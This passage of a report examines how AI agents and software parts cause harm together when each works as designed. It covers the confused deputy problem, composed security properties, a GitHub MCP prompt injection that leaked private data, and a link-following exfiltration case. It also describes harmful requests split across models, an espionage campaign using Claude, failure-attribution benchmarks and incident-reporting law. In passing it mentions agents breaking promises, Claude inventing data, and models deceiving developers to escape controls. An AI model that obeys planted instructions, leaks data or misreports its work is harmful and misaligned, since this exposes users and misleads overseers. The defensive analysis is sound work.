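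The agents could message each other at any time, which reduced direct conflicts between their edits but did not make the pairs more successful. Some agents broke explicit promises, which is a malfunction on any reasonable specification. Others were wrong about what their partner was doing and overwrote changes that they believed would merge cleanly. The contrast with the consulting teams probably comes from how the agents were organised. The consulting agents had assigned roles and managers, whereas the coding agents worked in separate copies of the program and had to coordinate everything themselves. Both results may change with newer models, but testing a single agent would not have revealed either.

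## How can an attacker do damage through functions that all work as designed?

In most of the cases so far, the dangerous combination arose by chance. An attacker can look for such a combination and produce it on purpose, so ordinary failure rates are a poor guide to the risk. A combination that arises once in a million normal sessions may never appear in testing, but someone who knows about it can produce it every time.

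### The confused deputy

The classic example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with some inessential details changed. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it should save debugging information. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user told the compiler to save the debugging information in the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

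The compiler wrote where the user told it to, and the operating system applied the permissions that Tymshare had set. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. Inspecting later changes to the compiler would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had changed that part of the code.

Hardy calls the compiler a *confused deputy* because it held authority from two sources and had no way to indicate which one it was using. It should have used the user's authority to write the debugging file and Tymshare's authority to write the statistics. If the compiler had rejected every debugging file in its own directory, it would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare instead let programs choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

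Hardy preferred to solve this problem with *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user without access to the billing records has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler, so the compiler cannot write to it on the user's behalf. Hardy's company made an operating system based on this idea, so he had an interest in promoting it, but the example supports his case.

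### Two secure systems that leak together

Tymshare had no precise rule for keeping the two authorities apart, but secrecy can fail even when every part of a system satisfies a precise mathematical rule. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examined whether such rules still hold when systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough helped to write, gives an example of a rule that does not hold after systems are connected.

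The rule is called *deducibility security*. Some users are allowed to see only a system's public activity, while others also send it secret inputs. The system is secure if nothing the public users see lets them rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

Machine A sends and receives secret messages for a while. It then publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" for the total number of secret messages it has sent and received. This reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A can send a secret message of its own at any time. If the output is "odd", A may have received one message and sent none, or received none and sent one. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside.

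Now connect the machines so that each one's secret outputs go to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both machines count every message that passes between them. Only a secret input from outside changes one count and not the other:

| Messages between A and B | Secret inputs from outside | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | even | even |
| 3 | none | odd | odd |
| 4 | one, to A | odd | even |
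| 3 | one, to A | even | odd |

A's output alone reveals nothing about the secret inputs, but someone who sees both outputs knows, whenever they differ, that at least one secret input has arrived. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems are not hard to combine into a very leaky one.

Each machine hid its secret inputs among its own unpredictable messages, and the connection lets the other machine count those messages too. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why standard theories of composition, such as assume-guarantee reasoning, do not directly apply to deducibility security. An engineer can check "the heater never runs while the window is open" against one history of the system at a time. Deducibility security requires that the system could have behaved differently, so an engineer has to check it against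 the whole set of possible histories. Removing some possible behaviour can therefore create a leak, although it can never cause a violation of the heater rule.

Some security properties do hold when systems are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that a closely related property holds if there is no feedback between the systems. The example had feedback, because messages went both ways. Brackin and colleagues describe a stricter property, *restrictiveness*, under which a secret input may not change anything that affects later public behaviour. B violates this, because a secret input just before "stop" changes its next output. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, showed that connecting restrictive systems produces a system that is also restrictive.

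### An agent with three permissions

An AI agent that handles someone's email or code is a deputy with far more authority than Tymshare's compiler. The programmer Simon Willison lists three features that together let an attacker steal data (Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*):

| Feature | Why users want it | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The agent can work with their files and messages | Something to steal |
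| Exposure to untrusted text | It can read web pages, emails and bug reports | A place to plant instructions |
| A channel to the outside | It can send messages, open links and publish work | A way to collect the data |

The theft requires all three permissions, so checking each one separately finds nothing wrong. Checking them in pairs may also miss the problem. For three on-off features, four tests can cover every pair of settings without switching on all three features at once. One test has every feature off, and each of the other three has a different pair on.

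In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. GitHub's connector lets an agent use a person's account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to tools. Anyone can post a bug report on a public repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the company planted instructions in a bug report on a demonstration account's public repository, then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open reports. The agent read the account's private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

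Invariant Labs attributed the problem to the agent system, not the connector's code, and concluded that GitHub alone could not solve it by changing its servers. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise reported that the demonstration did not directly exploit a vulnerability in the connector. Invariant Labs sells security tools for agent systems, so this diagnosis suits its business. But it is hard to fault the connector, which gave the agent access that the account's owner had.

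Willison notes that companies have quickly fixed almost all such leaks in their own products, usually by closing the outgoing channel. They cannot do this for users who combine tools from different makers.

Channels that can send data out can also be hard to recognise. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Claude's browsing tool could not open an address that an attacker had told it to make up, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened, and its choice of links conveyed the information. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

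### Has the model malfunctioned?

In the GitHub demonstration, the model obeyed a stranger. If that was a malfunction, the leak was not an interaction failure.

Willison points out that language models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but that they cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are reading. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar argument about *prompt injection*, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can mark an input to a database as data so that the database never runs it as a command, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. On this view, a model that follows planted instructions is doing what its developers built it to do. David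 C calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent these attacks.

But developers also train models to put the user's instructions above anything in a document, and they measure the results. In August 2026, Willison discussed a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of Claude Code in auto mode, where automatic checks replace most requests for the user's approval. The testers made 720 attack attempts based on 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. A company that advertises such results has in effect made resistance to planted text part of the specification, so it is reasonable to call it a malfunction if one of these models then follows a stranger's planted instructions.

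However, a specification can tolerate a small failure rate. Even 720 independent attempts would only rule out success rates above about 0.4%, and attackers do not choose their attempts at random. A model could meet a 99.9% resistance standard and still leak a user's files. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he is unsure how auto mode could catch planted instructions that look like a normal step in setting up a program. More training on known attacks may not be enough either, since Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that it left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

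Companies have not always been clear about what they promise. Willison quotes a researcher who said Google classified his report of a leak in its coding tool as "intended behavior". Yet Google's page for security researchers listed such leaks as known issues it was working to fix.

Some hijacked agents do contain a more ordinary defect. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the user's browser. Other browser extensions could make the agent read the user's email by faking the click that started one of its built-in tasks. The agent never checked whether a click was genuine, and programmers can fix that without changing how the model treats text.

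### Attacks divided into harmless requests

Attackers can also use AI systems directly and divide the work so that each request looks harmless. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with the models of the time. They combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that refused less often. In one experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security weakness. The capable model wrote a sound program, and the weaker model added the weakness. These are the results for one pair on 300 tasks:

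| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B alone, in one step | 2% |
| Llama 2 70B alone, with the task divided | 3% |
| Both models, with the task divided | 43% |

Dividing the task achieved little without the second model. The gain from adding a second model was smaller for some other pairs. For example, Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. The exact figures are uncertain because Claude 3 Opus generated the tasks and GPT-4 judged the answers.

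Claude 3 Opus did not malfunction here, since it was asked for sound code and supplied it. The weaker model arguably did malfunction if its developers meant it to refuse. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test their models together with others an attacker could use, and repeat the tests after release, because any new model could create a new dangerous combination.

A real espionage campaign used a similar division of labour within one company's product, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers' software divided the operation into tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Claude did 80 to 90% of the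 tactical work, while people approved the main steps.

Besides dividing the tasks, the attackers lied to Claude, claiming that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did malfunction, often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing data, but this hindered the attackers because they had to check its results.

According to Anthropic, the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. A pattern of requests can reveal an attacker when a single request does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as other users to make each of ten kinds of request. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is still only about 3 in 10,000. After all ten, if they are independent, it is about 86%. But about 14% of the accounts that make all ten belong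 to innocent users, probably including professional security testers. The method also fails if the attacker spreads the requests over several companies' models, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

### Restricting the combination

Designers can prevent many of these attacks by restricting which functions can be used together, even if each function is acceptable alone. For the GitHub problem, Invariant Labs proposed a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. The agent can still read public bug reports in one session and private code in another, but it can no longer do tasks that involve several repositories.

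GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode, which shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the code (GitHub (2025)). According to GitHub's documentation, in public repositories this filters out bug reports, proposed changes and comments from everyone else. An agent meant to sort the public's bug reports would therefore see few of them.

David C relays a more general rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An email assistant following this rule could not check its owner's calendar to answer a stranger's meeting request. The Record notes that the rule's proposer admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

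Asking the user to approve each action keeps the agent more useful, but people often miss the dangerous step. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous action during a session. Only 13.6% refused, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions.

Writing a separate rule for each dangerous combination soon becomes unmanageable, because 20 tools can form 1,140 groups of three. Hardy ran into a similar problem at Tymshare, where every new restriction on opening files broke some legitimate program. Closing a whole channel is simpler, as OpenAI did in June 2026 with an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing network requests. Planted text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's head of security said that losing some functions was worthwhile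 for people at elevated risk, but that the mode was not meant for everyone. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably protect against a determined attacker.

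## Why do incident reviews settle on a faulty part?

After a failure, a company usually holds an *incident review*, also called a postmortem, to find out what happened and what to change. This review should be the best chance to discover an interaction failure, since the harmful combination has now occurred and left records. But reviewers often blame one part, because the usual methods involve looking for something that went wrong.

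### How the interaction gets lost

The best-known method is *root cause analysis*. Reviewers collect data, chart the events that led to the problem, identify the root causes and recommend changes. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* applies these four steps to care homes. To find the causes, many teams use the "five whys". *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* explains that they work backwards from the problem, asking why it happened until they reach a cause whose correction should prevent a repeat.

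Suppose a building manager tries this on the heated room, where the heater runs below 21°C and the window opens above 19°C. Neither device reports an error and the display shows the temperature the occupant asked for, so the review doesn't start until the heating bill arrives. Failures in AI agents can also go unnoticed at first. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional programs, which raise an error at the point of failure. An agent's early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

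The manager then asks each maker for its records. The thermostat's log shows the heater running for about 21 hours a day, but only when the room was below 21°C. The window's log shows it open all day, with the room always above 19°C. Each log matches its device's specification. Someone has to put the two logs on one timeline to see the conflict, and neither maker has a reason to do that.

Records of AI agents often have a similar gap, because they show what each agent produced but not what it received from the others. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failed runs from a public collection with this kind of record. They judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them.

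Next, the manager asks why:

1. Why is the bill so high? The heater runs almost all day.
2. Why does it run all day? The room keeps cooling below 21°C.
3. Why does the room keep cooling? The window is open.
4. Why is the window open? The room is above 19°C.
5. Why is the room above 19°C? The heater runs almost all day.

The fifth answer is the same as the first. Asking again will not reach a root cause, because each device's behaviour helps to cause the other's. The manager has to stop somewhere, and a heating engineer will probably stop at the open window, and a window technician at the heater.

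In a larger system, reviewers often find something out of order before they notice any circle. Suppose a system has 50 parts, and each has a 2% chance each day of a small deviation unrelated to the accident, such as a late update or a skipped check. If the deviations are independent, the probability that at least one part deviates on the day of the accident is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. So even after a pure interaction failure, a reviewer looking for a malfunction will usually find one. Careful investigators check whether it contributed to the harm, as the regulators did with the late price data in the flash crash.

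Reviewers also like to stop at something they can change. The manager can turn the thermostat down to 20°C in a few seconds. The window stays open because 20 is still above 19, but heating the room now takes 110 × 15 = 1,650 watts instead of 1,760. The bill falls by 6%, the repair seems to have worked, and the manager closes the case. Neither maker is responsible for the relation between the two thresholds, so nobody is assigned to correct it.

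Hospitals have a similar preference for easy repairs. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites research by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that root cause analyses most often led to more training and reminders of existing policy, and rarely to a redesigned process. Training is easy to assign to one person or department, whereas a redesign may need several departments to agree. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) reports that factors other than an accident's causes influence which remedies investigators recommend.

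These habits rest on an assumption about how accidents happen, which researchers call an *accident model*. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight treated accidents as chains of causes, often complicated ones, and the causes investigators identified typically became specific problems to fix. An investigator who follows such a manual can list many causes and still have no place to record that two sound parts did not fit together. The study compared manuals, so it is better evidence of what investigators look for than of what they miss. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, published a similar criticism, which adds that people rarely notice the accident model behind their method. With CAST, an alternative method that Leveson used at Moerdijk, investigators ask why the controls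 on a process were inadequate.

### The case for root cause analysis

Defenders of root cause analysis can reply that this describes the method done badly. The care-home study states that a critical event has multiple causes that add up, and the four steps allow drawing a circle on the chart. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on mental health services, reports that people have praised the method as a systematic response that staff do not find threatening.

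The same review also cites critics who say that the method's name suggests a single cause and that the method treats causation as linear. Vrklevski and colleagues found that reviewers in mental health services rarely identify a root cause. They consider the method unsuitable for rare and complex events such as suicide.

Root cause analysis has a better record with events that recur. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes the UK's successful effort against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. A central part of the effort was requiring the patient's clinical team to carry out a root cause analysis of every bloodstream infection acquired in hospital. Other measures may also have contributed, but the analyses plausibly helped because hospitals can count infections. Staff who correct a suspected cause can check whether the number falls, which isn't possible after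 a suicide or a plant explosion.

Looking for a broken part first also saves time, because most incidents probably involve one. Suppose 90 of 100 incidents involve a malfunction, searching for one takes a day, and analysing the whole system takes ten. Analysing the whole system every time would take 1,000 days. Searching for a malfunction first, and analysing the whole system only in the ten cases without one, takes 100 + 10 × 10 = 200 days and leads to the repair of 90 faults.

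This reasoning is sound as long as the quick search finds nothing when nothing relevant has broken. But in the system with 50 parts, reviewers would find an unrelated deviation in about six of the ten remaining cases, and they might end the review there.

### Automatic searches for the guilty agent

AI developers have begun to automate the search. When a team of AI agents fails at a task, *failure attribution* means working out which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, which Chen and colleagues later re-examined. It is a public collection of 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling each run with one responsible agent and one step.

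Each label marks the earliest *decisive error* in a failed run as the cause. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success.

Zhang and colleagues then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, look for the labelled agent and step. The best method for finding agents showed the model the whole record at once and was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guesses. The best method for finding steps showed the record one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guesses. The models were therefore of some use in finding the agent but hardly any in finding the step. In the longest records, which had up to 130 steps, every method's accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero.

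Later systems are better at naming the agent. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant from 220 failed runs, with complete records of what each agent received as well as what it produced. Their main method named the right agent 65.9% of the time. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, improved a small model together with the software around it, and it reached 70.8% on the same benchmark. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, used a much simpler program that ranks the steps of a run by their words and fragments of words. Finding the right step remains hard, except where researchers planted the error themselves:

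| Study | Failed runs | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, natural failures | 14.2% |
| Su and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built agent system only | 29.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, natural failures | 30.3% |
| Su and colleagues | TraceElephant, natural failures | 28.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, natural failures | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, planted errors | 90.9% |

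The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Chen and colleagues told the model the correct answer to the task, and their figure drops to 26.1% without it. But complete records help. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the share of correct steps fell from 30% to 17%.

The high score in the last row is weak evidence about real incidents. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro took successful runs, planted an error in each, and kept the ones that then failed, so every run has a faulty step by design.

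Planted errors are also easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that judges each step on its own. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system from Who&When Pro, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. After the error was planted, the agent stopped writing down its reasoning, so choosing the last step that contained any reasoning gave the right answer in 99.7% of the runs.

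On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, whereas GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The program by Duan and colleagues may rely on similar clues, because it still found 87% of the planted errors after they masked the words that carry the content. That would be a serious weakness in finding interaction failures, because nobody can find a mismatch between two steps by reading each one alone.

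Newer models may well score higher on natural failures, but the correct answer also depends on a convention. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and another agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it at step 5. Under the rule for Who&When, the cause is step 3, because that was the first error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because the team could still have recovered until then. Both choices are reasonable, but they lead to repairs to different agents.

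Experts disagree even without such rules. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts reviewed 289 failed runs and could each mark any number of steps as causing the failure. All three experts marked 16.2% of these steps, while 56.1% were marked by only one. Some of this disagreement may only reflect that one expert marked steps more freely than another. But the paper also describes a real difference of opinion, in which one analyst expects an agent to search the web first and another accepts it starting with code. It concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one.

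Allowing several answers is an improvement, but each answer is still a step that some agent got wrong. *POIROT* (2026) similarly lets its system trace a fault to more than one component. Neither approach has a natural way to record that two agents each acted correctly but their combined actions caused harm. In the pricing simulations, a program of this kind would have to mark at least one agent as faulty or leave the high prices unexplained.

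Researchers sometimes leave out failures that no agent caused. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, collected 100 failed runs on a test of tool use, discarded 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure, and labelled the other 88. Su and colleagues trained their model on 3,400 runs with a single error each. Both choices make sense for training or testing a program that finds an agent's mistakes. But a program trained and tested only on such runs has never been given a case where the correct answer is "none of the agents", so there is no reason to trust it on one.

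### Categories and records for agent incidents

Human investigators do not have to name a single culprit. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three categories. The examples below come from their discussion of attacks with planted instructions, including EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to extract confidential data:

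| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, learning methods, the system prompt, and the code that connects the model to its tools | The code did not filter out malicious text |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | An attacker's email was in the inbox |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's |

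Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only for observable flaws in an agent's behavior and do not assume that agents think like people.

They could not fully explain EchoLeak from public information, and much of their paper is about the records needed for such an explanation. They recommend that developers keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and session identifiers. They also recommend keeping a history of changes to the system and details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Timestamps and identifiers would let an investigator put the components' logs on one timeline, which is what the manager of the heated room needed.

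Cost and privacy limit how long companies can keep such records. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. If people notice an interaction only from a quarterly bill or a gradual build-up of complaints, the evidence may already be gone. Harm that involves two companies' products is even harder to investigate, because each company keeps its own records.

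The three categories cover some interaction failures. Ezell and colleagues count the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which combined training changes, as a system factor. But the framework has no category for interactions between agents. In the pricing simulations, each agent noticed its rival's prices, understood them, and chose a profitable price. An investigator would find no cognitive error, and nothing on the form would direct them to consider the rival agent. Similarly, the three permissions that together let an attacker steal data would appear as separate entries, with nothing on the form to connect them. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and expect new factors to emerge.

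Public databases offer less, since they depend on news stories and voluntary reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) tries to improve on them by requiring information about how the agent's behaviour led to the incident, which the general databases do not explicitly request. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". One of the few methods it describes is Mylius's 2024 use of language models to suggest causes for fault trees of AI incidents. A *fault tree* works backwards from the harm to the events that could have produced it. It can show that two events had to coincide, but its branches usually end in failures of particular parts.

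Good records and categories are also of little use if nobody acts on them or has time to study them. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, people did not act on earlier warning signs, and the outside investigators had limited time and scope. The models misbehaved, so the incident was not purely an interaction failure.

### What companies have to report

Legal definitions influence which events get reviewed. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious damage to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "or" suggests that an event can count even if nothing malfunctioned.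 The European Commission published draft guidance explaining both terms in September 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

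The two hiring filters described earlier, which are fair separately but not together, could come from different companies. If someone then complained of discrimination, each provider would examine its own filter, find equal acceptance rates, and might honestly conclude that its system was not the cause. The employer would have the combined results, but Article 73 leaves the investigation to the provider. The rule against altering the system would preserve evidence about one filter, but the cause would be how the two overlap.

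In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (January 2026) criticised the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that a single system causes an incident through a single occurrence. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact. Their examples include the flash crash, fuel prices in Germany that rose when sellers' pricing programs began to react to one another, and the espionage campaign in which attackers divided their work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. They want the guidance to state that interactions between AI systems can cause unexpected behaviour, and to cover harm that builds up over many events.

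The Act is less narrow than their description of the draft, since it covers indirect harm and incidents without a malfunction. But their main point holds, because the duty to report falls on a provider that has linked the harm to its own system. Clearer guidance would not cover all of their examples. Fuel-pricing software, for instance, is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, so its makers would have no duty to report however the Commission defines an incident.

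Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents. The draft has no structured procedure for such reports. The proposal may be their most useful, because outsiders sometimes see problems that a provider's own tests miss, as users of Claude Code did.

Their criticism is of the draft, and final guidance could address it. The Act set the reporting duty to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, the only systems the duty covers.

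California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, has a narrower list. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The list covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident involving a frontier model, so the same damage caused by several ordinary models together would probably not count.

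## How do other safety-critical fields look for hazards that involve no fault?

Engineers who analyse a design for hazards have traditionally started, much like incident reviewers, with something going wrong. Their three best-known methods all begin with a failed part or a quantity that leaves its intended range. A newer method, STPA, begins with the harm and treats a fault as only one possible cause.

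### Methods that start from a failure or a deviation

In *fault tree analysis*, engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 to find out which combinations of failures could accidentally launch a Minuteman missile (Thomas, 2012, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*). One example from the original study is a hot water tank, which bursts only if the relief valve fails to lift and the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve also fails. Suppose the relief valve has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year and each of the other three has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the failures are independent, the tank has about 3 chances in 100,000 of bursting that year.

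*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the components, work out how each could fail, and trace the effects on the system. The US military had a procedure of this kind by 1949, and NASA later used the method in the Apollo programme. Thomas notes that FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it misses harm caused by a combination of failures, and that engineers spend much of their effort on failures that would hurt nobody.

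*HAZOP*, short for hazard and operability study, is common in chemical plants. A team goes through the plant section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For each deviation, such as "no flow", the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. This can find hazards that a search for failures would miss, because a flow can be too low even when every pump works.

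Here is what the three methods would probably produce for the heated room, where the heater runs below 21°C and the window opens above 19°C:

| Method | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Which failures could make the heater run while the window is open? | The thermostat sticks on, or the window sticks open |
| FMEA | What happens if the thermostat or the window motor fails? | The room gets too hot, too cold or stuffy |
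| HAZOP | What happens if the room is warmer or colder than intended? | The window or the heater corrects it |

The answers are all reasonable, but none of them includes the overlap between the two thresholds. If each failure in the first row has a 1 in 1,000 chance on a given day, the chance of heating with the window open is about 0.2% according to the fault tree, but it actually happens on every cold day.

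An engineer can add "the thresholds overlap" to a fault tree, but Thomas points out that the method gives little guidance on finding causes, so the tree mostly records what the engineer already had in mind. He reproduces a tree from air traffic control that lists reasons a controller might not notice two aircraft on conflicting paths, but omits the possibility that the controller doesn't see a warning on the screen.

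HAZOP has a similar weakness. "Less nitrogen flow" is the sort of deviation a team would have considered at Shell Moerdijk, where the flow was about half what the designers had calculated. But a team that believed the liquid could not react with the catalyst would probably have judged the consequences minor.

### STPA's four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of Leveson's view that safety is a matter of control, and that accidents happen when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, whether or not a part has failed. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides the analysis into four steps, which an invented example can illustrate.

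An online shop has ten servers. On a quiet morning, eight of them carry traffic and two are spare. Two AI agents look after them:

- The cost agent switches off any server that has carried no traffic for ten minutes.
- The reliability agent keeps a list of spare servers and refreshes it every 15 minutes. When a server passes 90% of its capacity, the agent moves half of that server's traffic to a spare.

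Each agent passes its own tests. The cost agent switches off an idle server, and the reliability agent moves traffic from an overloaded server to a running spare.

The analysis begins with the losses that the people concerned want to avoid. Here, customers might be unable to buy anything, or the shop might pay for servers it does not need. The engineers then name the hazards that could lead to these losses:

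- H1: Customers' requests go to servers that cannot answer them.
- H2: More servers are running than the traffic and a sensible reserve require.

Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping this list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out causes such as "server failure". Inverting a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For example, H1 becomes the constraint that requests must go only to servers that can answer them.

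In the second step, the engineers draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, by which commands, and with what feedback. The shop's operations team is at the top, the two agents are side by side below it, and the servers are at the bottom:

| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Operations team | Sets both agents' rules; switches servers on | Monthly bill; customers' complaints |
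| Cost agent | Switches servers off | Traffic on each server, every minute |
| Reliability agent | Moves traffic between servers | Load on each busy server, every minute; list of running, empty servers, every 15 minutes |

The two agents control the same process, but neither receives information about the other's commands. Leveson and Thomas discuss this arrangement, which lets both controllers act quickly but may leave each depending on assumptions about what the other is doing. They add that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to make such a flaw obvious.

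The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in particular circumstances. A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when the system needs it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Leveson and Thomas maintain that no fifth type is possible. For the two agents, the table might begin like this:

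| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost agent: switch off a server | A server stays on that neither the traffic nor the reserve needs (H2) | The server is one that the reliability agent counts as a spare (H1) | The server goes off just after traffic starts moving to it (H1) | Not applicable, because the command has no duration |
| Reliability agent: move traffic to a spare | A server stays overloaded (H1) | The spare is switched off (H1) | The spare has not finished starting up (H1) | The move stops early and leaves the first server overloaded (H1) |

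Every entry must state the circumstances that make a command hazardous, because the same command is usually harmless. Each entry can also become a constraint on one controller. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* gives the example of a chemical reactor that needs cooling water whenever its catalyst is flowing. "Computer opens catalyst valve when water valve not open" becomes a rule that the computer must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open.

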